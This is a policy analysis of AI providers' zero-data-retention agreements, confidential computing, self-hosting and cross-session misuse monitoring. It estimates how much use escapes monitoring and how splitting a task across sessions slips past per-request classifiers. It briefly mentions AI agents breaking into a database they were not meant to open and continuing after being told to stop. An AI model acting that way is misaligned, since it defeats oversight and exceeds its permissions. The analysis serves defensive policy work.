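Confidential computing now reduces a model's output only slightly when engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced output by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard software, the loss could reach 30% to 40%. Both researchers work for a confidential-computing company, which benefits from a low figure, but they also published the unfavourable results.

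Encrypting communication adds about 12 microseconds to each command the processor sends to a GPU, but the calculations themselves take no longer. In one artificial test, a model needed about 181 commands for each step, and protection made a step 2.41 times as long. When the researchers bundled the commands, protection made a step only 1.04 times as long.

Fully homomorphic encryption offers a stronger guarantee but is much slower. It lets a server compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, so the user doesn't have to trust the hardware to keep the data secret. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366.4 seconds to run a 128-token input, roughly 100 words, through a small language model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. An earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same task. The same chip could probably process the input unencrypted in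 around a hundredth of a second, which would make the encrypted version tens of thousands of times slower.

Another technique splits the computation among several parties so that none of them sees the full input. *RealmEye* (2026) cites one such system that runs several hundred times slower than ordinary processing. Unsurprisingly, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls protected hardware the only pragmatic option for now.

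If homomorphic encryption ever became fast enough, it would be worse for misuse detection than protected hardware. The server could run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the score would also be encrypted, and only the user would have the key. The provider couldn't even block a harmful request without help from the user's device.

### Three kinds of self-hosting

Companies that would rather not send data to a provider can run a model themselves. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that interest in this has grown since Anthropic introduced its storage requirement in June. Some executives also fear that AI companies will learn from their business and compete with them, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data.

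Self-hosting usually means using an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. If a company runs such a model on its own hardware, the developer sees none of the company's requests, and there is no cloud host. The developer may know how many people downloaded the weights from its own page, but not what they did with them or how many copies they passed on.

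The developer's main legal tool is the licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't restrict what people use a model for, while others, including Meta's Llama licences, forbid certain uses. A licence could also require operators to keep logs, but the developer would have no routine way to check that they did, and it can't recall a copy from someone who breaks the terms.

A company can instead install an open-weight model on machines it rents from a cloud host, whereas on Amazon Bedrock the cloud company runs the model. The developer still sees nothing, but the host knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Asad and Grunseid note that prompts, responses and weights are normally unencrypted in the machine's memory, where someone with enough access could read them. The host could therefore inspect the content in principle, though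 customers would expect its terms to rule out routine inspection. If the customer turns on confidential computing, the host loses most of that ability.

A host's terms can forbid cyberattacks, require proof of identity and let it suspend accounts. A host doesn't normally look at prompts, so it would probably act on a victim's complaint or unusual network traffic. Its records could still help investigators, because large models need expensive hardware. The model in the experiment by Alfano and colleagues has 501 billion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take at least three of the B200 GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested, so many people who wanted to misuse a model that large would have to rent the machines.

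In the third arrangement, the developer installs a closed model, whose weights it keeps secret, at a government or company site with no internet connection. Google offers its Gemini models in this form, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The developer can see only what the site chooses or agrees to report. Often no outside cloud company hosts the model, but if one operates the site, its authorised staff may have access to the machines.

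Contracts can do more here because the developer chooses its customers and can withhold future versions. The developer could require the site to run particular classifiers, keep logs for a fixed period, admit auditors and report serious misuse. The terms are rarely public, so it is hard to tell how often developers include these requirements.

Confidential computing could help enforce these terms, with the developer now verifying the customer's machine. The developer could encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine whose attestation showed that the required monitor was running. A customer who removed the monitor would then lose access to the model. However, the customer would have the server in its own building, where the attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues is easiest. A forged attestation could make a machine without the monitor look like one with it. I wouldn't count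 on this arrangement against a hostile government, though it might deter an ordinary company from quietly turning the monitor off.

### What an operator can remove

The four arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What the developer can observe | What a cloud host can observe | Who can remove the misuse checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted service, such as Private Processing | Approved logs and counters; any web searches | Encrypted traffic | The provider, by releasing new software |
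| Open weights on the customer's hardware | Nothing | No host | The customer |
| Open weights in a rented account | Nothing | Account, payment, computing and network use; possibly content | The customer |
| Closed model at an isolated site | What the site reports | Often no outside host | The customer, if it can defeat the developer's protection |

A user of an encrypted service can't switch off its classifiers, because they run on the provider's machines. If the provider weakened them, the software's fingerprint would normally change, and researchers with access to the new version might notice.

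With open weights, the customer decides whether to run a classifier at all. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but the customer can weaken those refusals with further training. Alfano and colleagues' classifier costs very little to run, so a company could easily use one like it to watch for misuse by its own staff, but a criminal with the same model would leave the classifier out.

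Self-hosting can therefore improve monitoring when the operator is honest. An insurance company that runs its own model can keep its employees' prompts and compare them across months. But like a ZDR customer with its own logs, it may lack the expertise to recognise an attack. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the cybersecurity firm Optiv, told Forlini that companies that bring AI in-house are "trading control for responsibility".

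Companies that host their own models also give up some capability. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Forlini says companies may notice the difference in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Smaller models that fit on an office computer are further behind.

This gap limits how much more harm someone can do by avoiding closed models. If an attack needs abilities that only the newest closed models have, the attacker has to go through a provider or an isolated site, or steal the weights. Monitoring can still help in such cases, which is a good reason to concentrate it on the most capable models.

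However, if open-weight developers keep pace, a level of hacking ability that leads a provider to require stored records today will be available without monitoring some months later. Defenders can use those months to fix vulnerable software, but the provider can't lengthen the delay by keeping records.

The gap between closed and open-weight models already offers little protection against less demanding misuse. The person in Bangladesh who used Claude to produce false news stories could probably have done the same work with an open-weight model. People can also use both kinds of model together, in which case the closed model's provider sees only part of what they are doing.

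## How much AI use escapes cross-session monitoring

No major AI provider appears to publish the share of its traffic that runs under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI gave no figure when it defended ZDR in August 2026, and Anthropic gave none when it announced its customer-held alternative. Outsiders have to work from revenue figures, usage data and the privacy settings of popular tools, which support only a wide estimate. Between a fifth and three fifths of AI use probably escapes cross-session monitoring, and ZDR agreements account for about a third of that.

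A request counts as escaping here if nobody outside the customer keeps its text after the model answers. This tests only whether cross-session monitoring is possible. A provider may store text for 30 days and never compare one day's requests with another's, so the share that goes unmonitored is probably higher. On the other hand, the test ignores any classifier results that a provider keeps after deleting the text, so it may count some requests that could still be monitored.

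### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's figures are the most useful because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Its filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of that, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% of revenue in 2023 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026).

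The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that business customers account for 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If all the cloud sales went to businesses, about 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses buying through a cloud company, 32% from businesses buying directly, and 20% from everyone else, mostly consumers. The split is approximate because the two sources don't cover exactly the same period.

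Anthropic has access to some of the 48%, because it handles the stored data itself for customers of Claude Platform on AWS. Customers who use covered models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud must also accept storage, but the records stay with the cloud company.

OpenAI and Google have published no comparable split. OpenAI probably earns a larger share of its revenue from consumers than Anthropic does, and a smaller share through cloud providers, so Anthropic's proportions can't be assumed to match the whole market's.

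### Coding tools

The best evidence on how many people use ZDR when it is easy to get comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its "privacy mode" relies on ZDR agreements with its model providers. According to Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese version of its security page, more than half of its users have the mode enabled. The figure was already 50% in May 2025 (Willison, 2025).

Defaults explain much of this. Cursor turns privacy mode on for every member of a team, and individual users, including free users, can turn it on. ZDR may cover a larger share of Cursor's traffic than of its users, since team members probably use the tool for more hours a day than people trying it for free.

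The mode has some gaps. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* warns that providers may store text that triggers their abuse detectors. Cursor labels models that don't offer ZDR, or requires an administrator to switch them on.

Zed, a rival editor, goes further and makes ZDR the default for all the models it hosts. Zed's *AI Privacy* makes an exception for models whose providers require data retention for safety, such as Anthropic's covered models.

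Programmers may care more than most customers about keeping their work secret, and few other products make ZDR this easy to get. Half is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for businesses that buy directly from a provider, but probably too high as a best guess.

### OpenRouter and the popularity of open models

OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of models through one account, so its records show which models developers choose when switching is easy. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of usage by late 2025. All of the researchers worked for OpenRouter or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

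Open-weight models' share has since grown quickly. Tunguz, a technology investor, found that they produced 69.1% of the tokens in a later snapshot. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models alone went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half by the summer.

None of these figures measures self-hosting, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't send its requests through OpenRouter. When someone uses the same model through OpenRouter, a hosting company runs it and could keep a log.

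OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they can change models daily to save money, unlike a bank with an annual contract. Aubakirova and colleagues think closed models remain stronger in regulated industries and large companies, and Tunguz cautions that open models are still only "a fraction of overall inference" (running models to answer requests).

The data shows that open-weight models are now good enough for a great deal of ordinary work, so many companies could self-host. The evidence that they are doing so comes mostly from interviews, such as Forlini's, and includes no percentages.

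### A low and a high estimate

The calculation divides AI use into five kinds. For each kind, it multiplies the share of all use by the part for which nobody outside the customer keeps the text, then adds the results:

share escaping = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + s₃u₃ + s₄u₄ + s₅u₅,

where s is the share of use and u is the part without records. The shares are meant as shares of tokens, but the only published splits are of revenue, so they rest partly on revenue and partly on judgment.

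| Kind of use | Low: share of use | Low: part without records | Low: escapes | High: share of use | High: part without records | High: escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts | 45% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Default business access | 24% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| ZDR access, bought directly | 6% | 100% | 6% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Cloud resale | 20% | 40% | 8% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
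| Self-hosting | 5% | 100% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 19% | 100% | | 60% |

The assumptions behind each row are as follows.

- Consumer accounts: the high case gives the whole market Anthropic's 20%. The low case assumes that consumers matter much more to the other companies. Providers normally store consumer chats, and Anthropic's June storage rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its most capable models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The 5% in the high case allows for encrypted services such as WhatsApp's.
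- Default business access: OpenAI and Anthropic log this by default, but Google logs Gemini prompts only when a classifier finds them suspicious. The high case assumes that a fifth of default use works Google's way.
- ZDR access: the high case puts half of direct business use under ZDR, in line with Cursor. The low case puts a fifth there, which is a guess. Both ignore the small amount of flagged text that providers keep.
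- Cloud resale: Anthropic's 48% is probably well above the average for the market, so both cases use much less. This row includes hosting companies that run open-weight models. The high case assumes that most customers use services like Bedrock, which stores nothing for most models. The low case assumes that most use services that keep records by default, such as OpenAI's models on Azure.
- Self-hosting: no reliable measurement supports either figure. The high case assumes that some of the enthusiasm for open models on OpenRouter carries over to companies' own machines.

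The true total could fall outside these cases. If self-hosting were 30% of use and the other kinds shrank in proportion, the high total would be 67%. Cloud companies also often don't share their records with the developer, and if those records didn't count at all, the low and high totals would be 31% and 65%.

The same assumptions give a narrower range for Anthropic. If 20% to 50% of direct business sales are under ZDR and 40% to 80% of cloud sales are without records, about 26% to 54% of Anthropic's revenue would come from use that escapes cross-session monitoring. Cloud resale would account for most of that revenue at both ends of the range.

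In the market estimate, ZDR bought directly from a provider makes up 6 of the 19 percentage points of unmonitored use in the low case and 20 of the 60 in the high case. A rule ending direct ZDR would therefore leave roughly two thirds of that use unmonitored, and might push some customers into self-hosting. Rules that apply to a model on every cloud would cover considerably more of it.

### Who asks for zero retention

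Anthropic's consultation on its customer-held system gives some idea of who wants ZDR. The more than 100 customers it consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest American companies by revenue) and every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Anthropic also worked with an association whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large banks.

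The demand extends beyond banks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes companies that limit which models employees may use and for which tasks. A consultant told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's storage rule.

In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and said it posed "real risks to our business success". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the retention problem among several reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. He also blames unpopular models and a strong competitor, so it's hard to say how much of the slowdown came from data retention.

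None of this shows how much traffic runs under ZDR. Anthropic presumably sought out customers who cared about the issue, and a bank can insist on ZDR but send little traffic. Since OpenAI lets customers apply ZDR project by project, a bank might use it for takeover plans and leave ordinary logging on for its marketing department.

### Shares of customers, revenue, tokens and risk

Even if only 2% of a provider's customers have ZDR, they could account for half of its traffic. Customers get ZDR through a sales team, which favours large companies, and large companies send far more traffic than small ones. PitchBook counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. If many of these have ZDR, the share of Anthropic's traffic under ZDR would be much larger than the share of its customers who have it.

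The number of customers with ZDR agreements also doesn't show how many people those agreements cover, since one customer can have many users. Cursor had more than a million daily users in December 2025, according to Contrary Research. If half of them were in privacy mode, Cursor's ZDR agreements would cover about half a million people a day.

Revenue and token volume diverge because prices per token vary. As Chinese open models spread on OpenRouter, its token volume nearly tripled while its revenue per token fell by about 60%, according to Asplund. Cheap models therefore account for a larger share of tokens than of revenue. Self-hosted use doesn't appear in any model provider's revenue, though it may account for a lot of tokens.

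For safety, the share that matters is ZDR's share of risk, which can differ from its share of use. Suppose ZDR covers 20% of use, as in the high case. If a ZDR request is a fifth as likely as other requests to be part of serious misuse, ZDR accounts for about 5% of that misuse, but if it is twice as likely, ZDR accounts for a third.

Token counts are also a poor guide to harm because they don't show what the tokens were used for. A million tokens used to summarise insurance claims matter less than ten thousand used to plan an attack on a hospital. Unmonitored use of an old, weak model should likewise count for less than unmonitored use of a new, more capable one.

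A provider could publish the share of each model's tokens that falls under ZDR, and how much of that traffic comes with a stable identifier for each end user. These figures would make it much clearer how much use escapes cross-session monitoring, and they wouldn't reveal anything about individual customers. They would be most useful for the most capable models.

### What vetting can replace

Providers approve ZDR customers individually, so those customers are not a random sample of users. An approved insurer, for example, has a legal identity, a contract and a reputation to lose, and the provider knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. Someone running a fraud from a rented server is unlikely to apply for ZDR or to be approved.

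Vetting can therefore partly replace cross-session monitoring. If a group of accounts includes ten misusers like the one in the worked example, a provider that pools their classifier scores catches about six and misses four. If vetting keeps nine of the ten from getting ZDR, only one is left, even though the provider monitors nobody across sessions. The two methods miss equally many misusers when vetting keeps out 61% of them.

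Vetting looks even better when harmless accounts differ in their normal scores, because that variation cut monitoring's detection rate to 3% in the harder version of that example. Vetting also works before any harm is done, while monitoring takes time to gather evidence.

But vetting has little effect on a misuser who gets through. Monitoring can catch misuse on any later request, while an approval made in March doesn't show what a customer does in October. OpenAI hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't check how strict its vetting is. The 90% in the example is only an illustration.

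The bigger problem is that a provider vets the company that signs a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, not the people who use its product. A free Cursor user can turn on privacy mode without applying to OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter likewise offers ZDR as a setting for a whole account or a single request.

For users like these, vetting does little more than confirm that the company in the middle is genuine, and that company may not be well placed to notice misuse. Cursor, for example, runs separate copies of its services for privacy-mode requests and disables most of their logging so that code and prompts aren't logged by accident. It may still run classifiers for abuse, but an investigator would find little in the ordinary logs.

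Employees of approved companies are probably less likely than average to misuse a model deliberately, but traffic from a product open to the public probably carries about the same risk as any other public traffic. A provider that wanted to rely on vetting instead of monitoring would have to treat employee and public use differently. For example, it could offer ZDR for public products only if the customer identifies each user and keeps its own records.

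### Thieves, insiders and runaway agents

Misuse can come from a
 properly approved account if its credentials are stolen. Someone who steals a bank's API key can use it under the bank's ZDR agreement and benefit from the trust the bank earned during vetting. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

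A careless thief would still be fairly easy to notice, because usage statistics would show a sudden jump in requests at three in the morning. A patient thief could stay within the bank's usual volume and barely change the account's average score, because a single user has little effect on the average of a large account. Without the text of the requests, nobody could see that an account used for loan applications was now being used to ask about network intrusion.

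Keys can also leak through AI services. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the security firm Dragos sent out nearly 2 million bait prompts and found three AI providers that had been breached. Someone tested stolen AWS keys within hours. McDaniel has an interest in the conclusion that ZDR is not enough, because McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools for keeping such secrets out of prompts. Still, a thief can use an AWS key with the right permissions to run models on Bedrock, which would not store the thief's prompts for most models.

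A bank employee who wants to use Claude to get around the bank's own controls already has approved access, so they don't need a stolen key, and their request looks like everyone else's. The customer is in a better position than the provider to detect this. Anthropic found that large companies have long monitored their staff for insider threats, and many could compare an employee's prompts with building records or file downloads that AI providers don't see. A small company with ZDR may not do any of this.

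AI agents can cause harm that no one intended. As an example of what cross-session monitoring can catch, Pogorelec describes an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into a database it was never meant to open. OpenAI also worries about an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Vetting the customer doesn't help in these cases, because the customer did nothing wrong and may not know what the agent did.

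This risk may be concentrated among the customers who have ZDR. Large companies can afford to run many agents for long periods, and they give those agents access to valuable systems. As companies hand more work to agents, safety will probably depend less on the good character of approved customers and more on the quality of the records they keep themselves.

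## Exceptions for flagged content, severe risk and legal duties

Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements contain exceptions, so a provider may still have some prompts, responses or images to examine after someone steals a key or an agent breaks into a database.

The table gives the main terms as of late 2026, including Amazon's rule for OpenAI's models, which customers with full ZDR escape.

| Exception | What triggers it | What the provider keeps | For how long | Who may read it | Notice to the customer |
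|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible child sexual abuse material | A classifier flags an image | The image | Not published; at least a year after a report | OpenAI reviewers; NCMEC and police after a report | None promised |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI suspects a severe risk, then a classifier flags content | Flagged content from the named models | Not published | OpenAI reviewers | In writing, in advance |
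| AWS: OpenAI models on Bedrock | A classifier flags traffic | The flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated systems | None promised; AWS may email questions |
| Anthropic: flagged content | Automated systems flag a chat or session | Prompts and responses | Up to two years | Not published | None promised |
| Anthropic: legal duties | A law or court requires storage | Whatever the duty covers | As the duty requires | Depends on the duty | None promised |

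### Images of child sexual abuse

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when a customer submits them. If a classifier flags possible CSAM, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, whatever the customer's retention settings. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to an image that the reviewer clears.

The US federal statute *Reporting requirements of providers* requires an online provider with "actual knowledge" of apparent CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline and makes the reports available to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for each later one.

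A provider that files a report must also preserve its contents for a year, along with other "reasonably accessible" files that may give context, and must limit which staff can see them. The period was 90 days until the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended it. For a ZDR customer, the provider has usually deleted the surrounding prompts before it files a report, so little context may be left to preserve.

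The statute expressly leaves providers free not to monitor users or scan their content for CSAM. OpenAI explains its exception by pointing to the duty to report, but that duty begins only once somebody knows about the material. OpenAI chooses to scan, and to hold any image the classifier flags until a reviewer makes a decision. If it didn't hold these images, it would have to report every false alarm or discard each image before anyone could check it.

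Few people object to this exception, for good reasons. Criminal law defines the category, and almost no business needs to send such images to an AI model. The provider is legally required to report the material once it knows about it. According to the law firm WSGR, the provider is protected from liability for reporting and preserving the material unless it acts recklessly or worse.

A single image can also be enough evidence. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 the list had 12.1 million entries. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from matches to known material. A reviewer can assess such a match without seeing the user's earlier sessions, but may need them to tell whether a question about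 remote access came from an attacker or an administrator.

Child exploitation is harder to detect in conversations than in images. The 2024 Act extended the reporting duty to the enticement and sex trafficking of children, which can unfold over many messages, but OpenAI's exception covers only images. In Anthropic's figures, grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor account for 193 reports, or about 1%. The share may be low because people seldom use Claude for these things, but they are also difficult to recognise in one message.

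On Bedrock, AWS may block a request that contains apparent CSAM and return an error, which alerts the customer. AWS may also store the material, but only to decide whether it is CSAM. AWS doesn't explain how such storage fits with Bedrock's "none" setting, which forbids storage.

Customers also have duties. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to register with NCMEC or a local hotline and to keep documentation of any incident they report. A software company that promises its clients zero retention therefore needs the same exception in its contracts with them.

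### When OpenAI withdraws zero retention

OpenAI's other exception, Safety Retention, covers much more than images. It works in four steps:

1. OpenAI decides that withdrawing ZDR from a particular customer for particular models is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity".
2. It notifies the customer in writing before the change takes effect.
3. Its classifiers check what the customer sends to those models and what comes back.
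4. If they detect a potential breach of OpenAI's usage policies or the customer's agreement, OpenAI may keep that content and have staff read it.

Nothing changes for content that the classifiers don't flag. OpenAI also reserves the right to move customers to Private Retention, which stores content in encrypted logs that OpenAI staff don't normally read.

OpenAI can place a customer under Safety Retention only if there is a severe risk, but after that it may keep any content that appears to breach any of its usage policies. At a hospital, that could include patient information, which OpenAI's reviewers may then read.

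OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk activity" in its data documentation. It also doesn't specify how far ahead it gives notice, whether it gives a reason, or how a customer gets ZDR back.

Safety Retention is probably most useful when OpenAI receives a tip about an approved customer, or sees the customer's tally of suspicious requests rise. Without it, OpenAI would have to choose between cutting off a customer that might be innocent and continuing to serve it without keeping a record of its requests. But Safety Retention applies only from the notice onwards, so OpenAI can't use it to recover the requests that made it suspicious.

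### Flagged content at Amazon and Anthropic

AWS analyses flagged traffic to OpenAI's models "offline", after the model has answered. Its software could therefore compare a customer's flagged requests with each other for up to 30 days. The rule does not apply to four open-weight OpenAI models that Bedrock also hosts.

AWS staff don't normally read this traffic. AWS says they review content only for models whose developers require human review, and it lists only Anthropic models. AWS decides requests for full ZDR separately for each account and model, in coordination with the developer, so OpenAI has some say over which Bedrock customers are exempted from the rule.

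If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask how they use Bedrock, and may suspend customers who don't reply. This is a sensible way to get context that AWS hasn't stored, but it depends on someone reading the email sent to the account's address, which AWS reminds customers to monitor.

Anthropic's exception for flagged content applies to every ZDR customer without a prior decision about that customer. The two-year limit on keeping flagged text is about 24 times as long as the 30 days Anthropic keeps an ordinary API customer's unflagged text. Elsewhere Anthropic states the exception more broadly, saying it won't store text "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse or harm". That wording doesn't require a flag, so it might also cover text that an investigator wants for another reason.

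Anthropic also makes an exception for legal holds, which are instructions to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or investigation. As the order in the New York Times case showed, a hold usually preserves little data from a ZDR customer. But a court or the police can ask for flagged content as long as it exists.

Such requests are becoming more common. OpenAI received 75 government requests for users' content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the number of requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026. These figures cover all its users, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether any of the requests involved users with ZDR.

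### How much of a ten-step task survives

Apart from the legal duties, all these exceptions rely on a classifier to select what the provider keeps. If the classifier judges each request separately, the provider loses the harmless-looking parts of a pattern of misuse, as happens with Google's logging.

Suppose a misuser splits a task into ten steps and carries out each in a separate session. If the classifier flags each step independently with probability f, the provider keeps 10f steps on average, and the chance that it keeps none is (1 − f)¹⁰.

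A realistic f may be about 2%. At roughly that rate, a monitor would catch 20% of attacks with ten independent parts. The single-conversation monitor in the experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues caught the same share of divided attacks.

The table also shows how many harmless requests the provider would keep at each flag rate, using the weak classifier from the earlier worked example (δ = 0.2).

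| Chance that each step is flagged | Steps kept, on average | Chance that none is kept | Chance that two or more are kept | Harmless requests also kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 82% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1 | 35% | 26% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 99% | 42% |

At 2%, the provider usually has none of a task's steps stored, and it has two to compare in fewer than one task in sixty. Lowering the threshold enough to keep half the steps would also mean storing 42% of customers' harmless requests, which could not reasonably be called zero retention. With a better classifier (δ = 1.0), keeping half the steps would still mean storing about 16% of harmless requests, which is a lot.

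Safety Retention does even worse because it starts late. If OpenAI becomes suspicious and gives notice after the fourth step, the first four are already lost. At a flag rate of 2%, it would keep an average of 0.12 of the remaining six steps.

Flag-triggered retention works much better when the misuser stays in one long conversation than when they spread the task over several sessions or accounts. Each request in a conversation normally includes the earlier steps, so a flag on the seventh step would usually preserve the first six as well. At the same 2% rate, the provider would keep about one step on average instead of 0.2. The classifier would also see the earlier steps, which should make later flags more likely.

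A provider could improve the exception by keeping a running suspicion score for each account. Once the score got high enough, the provider would retain everything the account sent from then on, including requests that looked harmless, but it would still lack the earlier requests. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, and its terms don't require a flag to come from a single request, but it hasn't announced that it uses a running score this way.

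Even one retained request can give the provider a reason to contact the customer, who may have records of the other nine steps.

### Whether notice warns the misuser

OpenAI promises written notice before it starts keeping flagged content, which gives a misuser the chance to stop, be more careful, or move to another provider or an open-weight model. The investigation may then end with no evidence.

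How much this matters depends on who the misuser is. OpenAI notifies the customer, so if the misuser is a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key, the notice will probably go to someone who wants to catch them. The customer can then check its own logs without telling the suspect. Notice is most harmful when the customer itself is the misuser, for example a front company that got through vetting. In that case OpenAI can suspend the account instead, and the terms don't require it to say what made it suspicious.

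Stopping the misuse has some value even without evidence, because a group that abandons its plan or has to repeat its work on a weaker model loses time. But giving notice makes the provider less likely to find out which victims to warn.

Customers have good reason to want advance notice of changes to data retention. For example, a law firm that has promised its clients zero retention needs to stop sending their documents before the change takes effect. Securosis, a security research firm, criticised AWS for introducing storage for new Claude models "with no warning", and for a design that lets anyone with a suitable key change the setting for a whole account.

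On balance, OpenAI's choice seems right for customers that have a security team and something to lose. Secret retention would catch a few more front companies, but every other ZDR customer would have to assume that OpenAI might already be keeping their data. Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't promise notice, so a misuser gets no warning from the process, and an honest customer may never learn that Anthropic has kept some of the customer's text for two years.

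### Whether vague triggers hollow out the promise

Critics could fairly object that a zero-retention promise with broad enough exceptions doesn't commit the provider to much. "Severe risk activity" could mean an attempt to build a biological weapon, but it could also cover whatever OpenAI comes to consider a severe risk later. "Combat misuse or harm" is even vaguer. A bank's lawyers can't tell from either phrase how likely the provider is to store a given document.

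An exception for flagged content also covers harmless requests flagged by mistake. If a classifier flags one in every 1,000 harmless requests, a customer that sends ten million requests a year would have about 10,000 harmless exchanges eligible for storage. A security company's flagged requests would tend to describe its clients' weaknesses, and a hospital's might concern overdoses or self-harm, so the exceptions would expose some of the material that customers most wanted to protect.

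Enforcement decisions can be wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans, equal to 11% of the appeals. Those appeals came from all kinds of users, so they don't measure the error rate for flagged ZDR content. A ZDR customer also can't appeal a flag it doesn't know about.

Providers can partly justify leaving these exceptions vague. They can't list every severe risk in advance, and a precise list of what triggers storage would help people avoid triggering it. OpenAI also reduces the uncertainty by notifying affected customers and naming the models involved. A bank therefore knows that OpenAI hasn't placed it under Safety Retention unless it has received a notice, in which case it can switch to another model.

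But that answer doesn't justify leaving out the retention period. OpenAI could set a maximum for content kept under Safety Retention without telling misusers anything useful, and Anthropic could state who may read flagged text from ZDR customers. The CSAM exception shows that customers will accept an exception without notice if they know exactly what it covers. When the category is vague, they need notice and a short time limit to reassure them instead.

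### How often providers use the exceptions

No provider appears to publish how much content from ZDR customers it has retained under any of these exceptions. The closest figures are for OpenAI's CyberTipline reports of CSAM, which rose 69%, from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. These figures cover all of OpenAI's services, and the company may file several reports about the same user or image.

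Industry totals are even less helpful. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible CSAM in model training data. These reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form.

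OpenAI hasn't published a comparable count for Safety Retention. The number of customers that have received a notice would show whether OpenAI uses this power routinely or only in emergencies.

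## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 and its replacement

The exceptions in ZDR agreements let a provider keep only small parts of a customer's traffic, but on 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR at all for its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Twelve weeks later it announced that eligible businesses could use Fable under ZDR, although the monitoring system meant to replace the 30-day retention rule wasn't ready. The episode helps show whether a provider can withdraw ZDR from customers who rely on it.

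### What the rule required

The rule applies to covered models, which Anthropic defines as Claude models whose capabilities go substantially beyond those of earlier generations and make misuse riskier. The definition gives software engineering and cybersecurity as examples but sets no numerical threshold, so Anthropic has to judge each model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is limited to approved partners. Anthropic added version 5.1 of both on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November.

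Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored consumer chats and ordinary business traffic. Organisations with ZDR could keep it for older models, but Anthropic's servers rejected their requests to Fable 5. According to the AI-security site JetStream, the list of models available to these organisations either left Fable 5 out or showed it as disabled. To use Fable 5, a customer had to turn on storage, but it could do this in one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep ZDR in the others.

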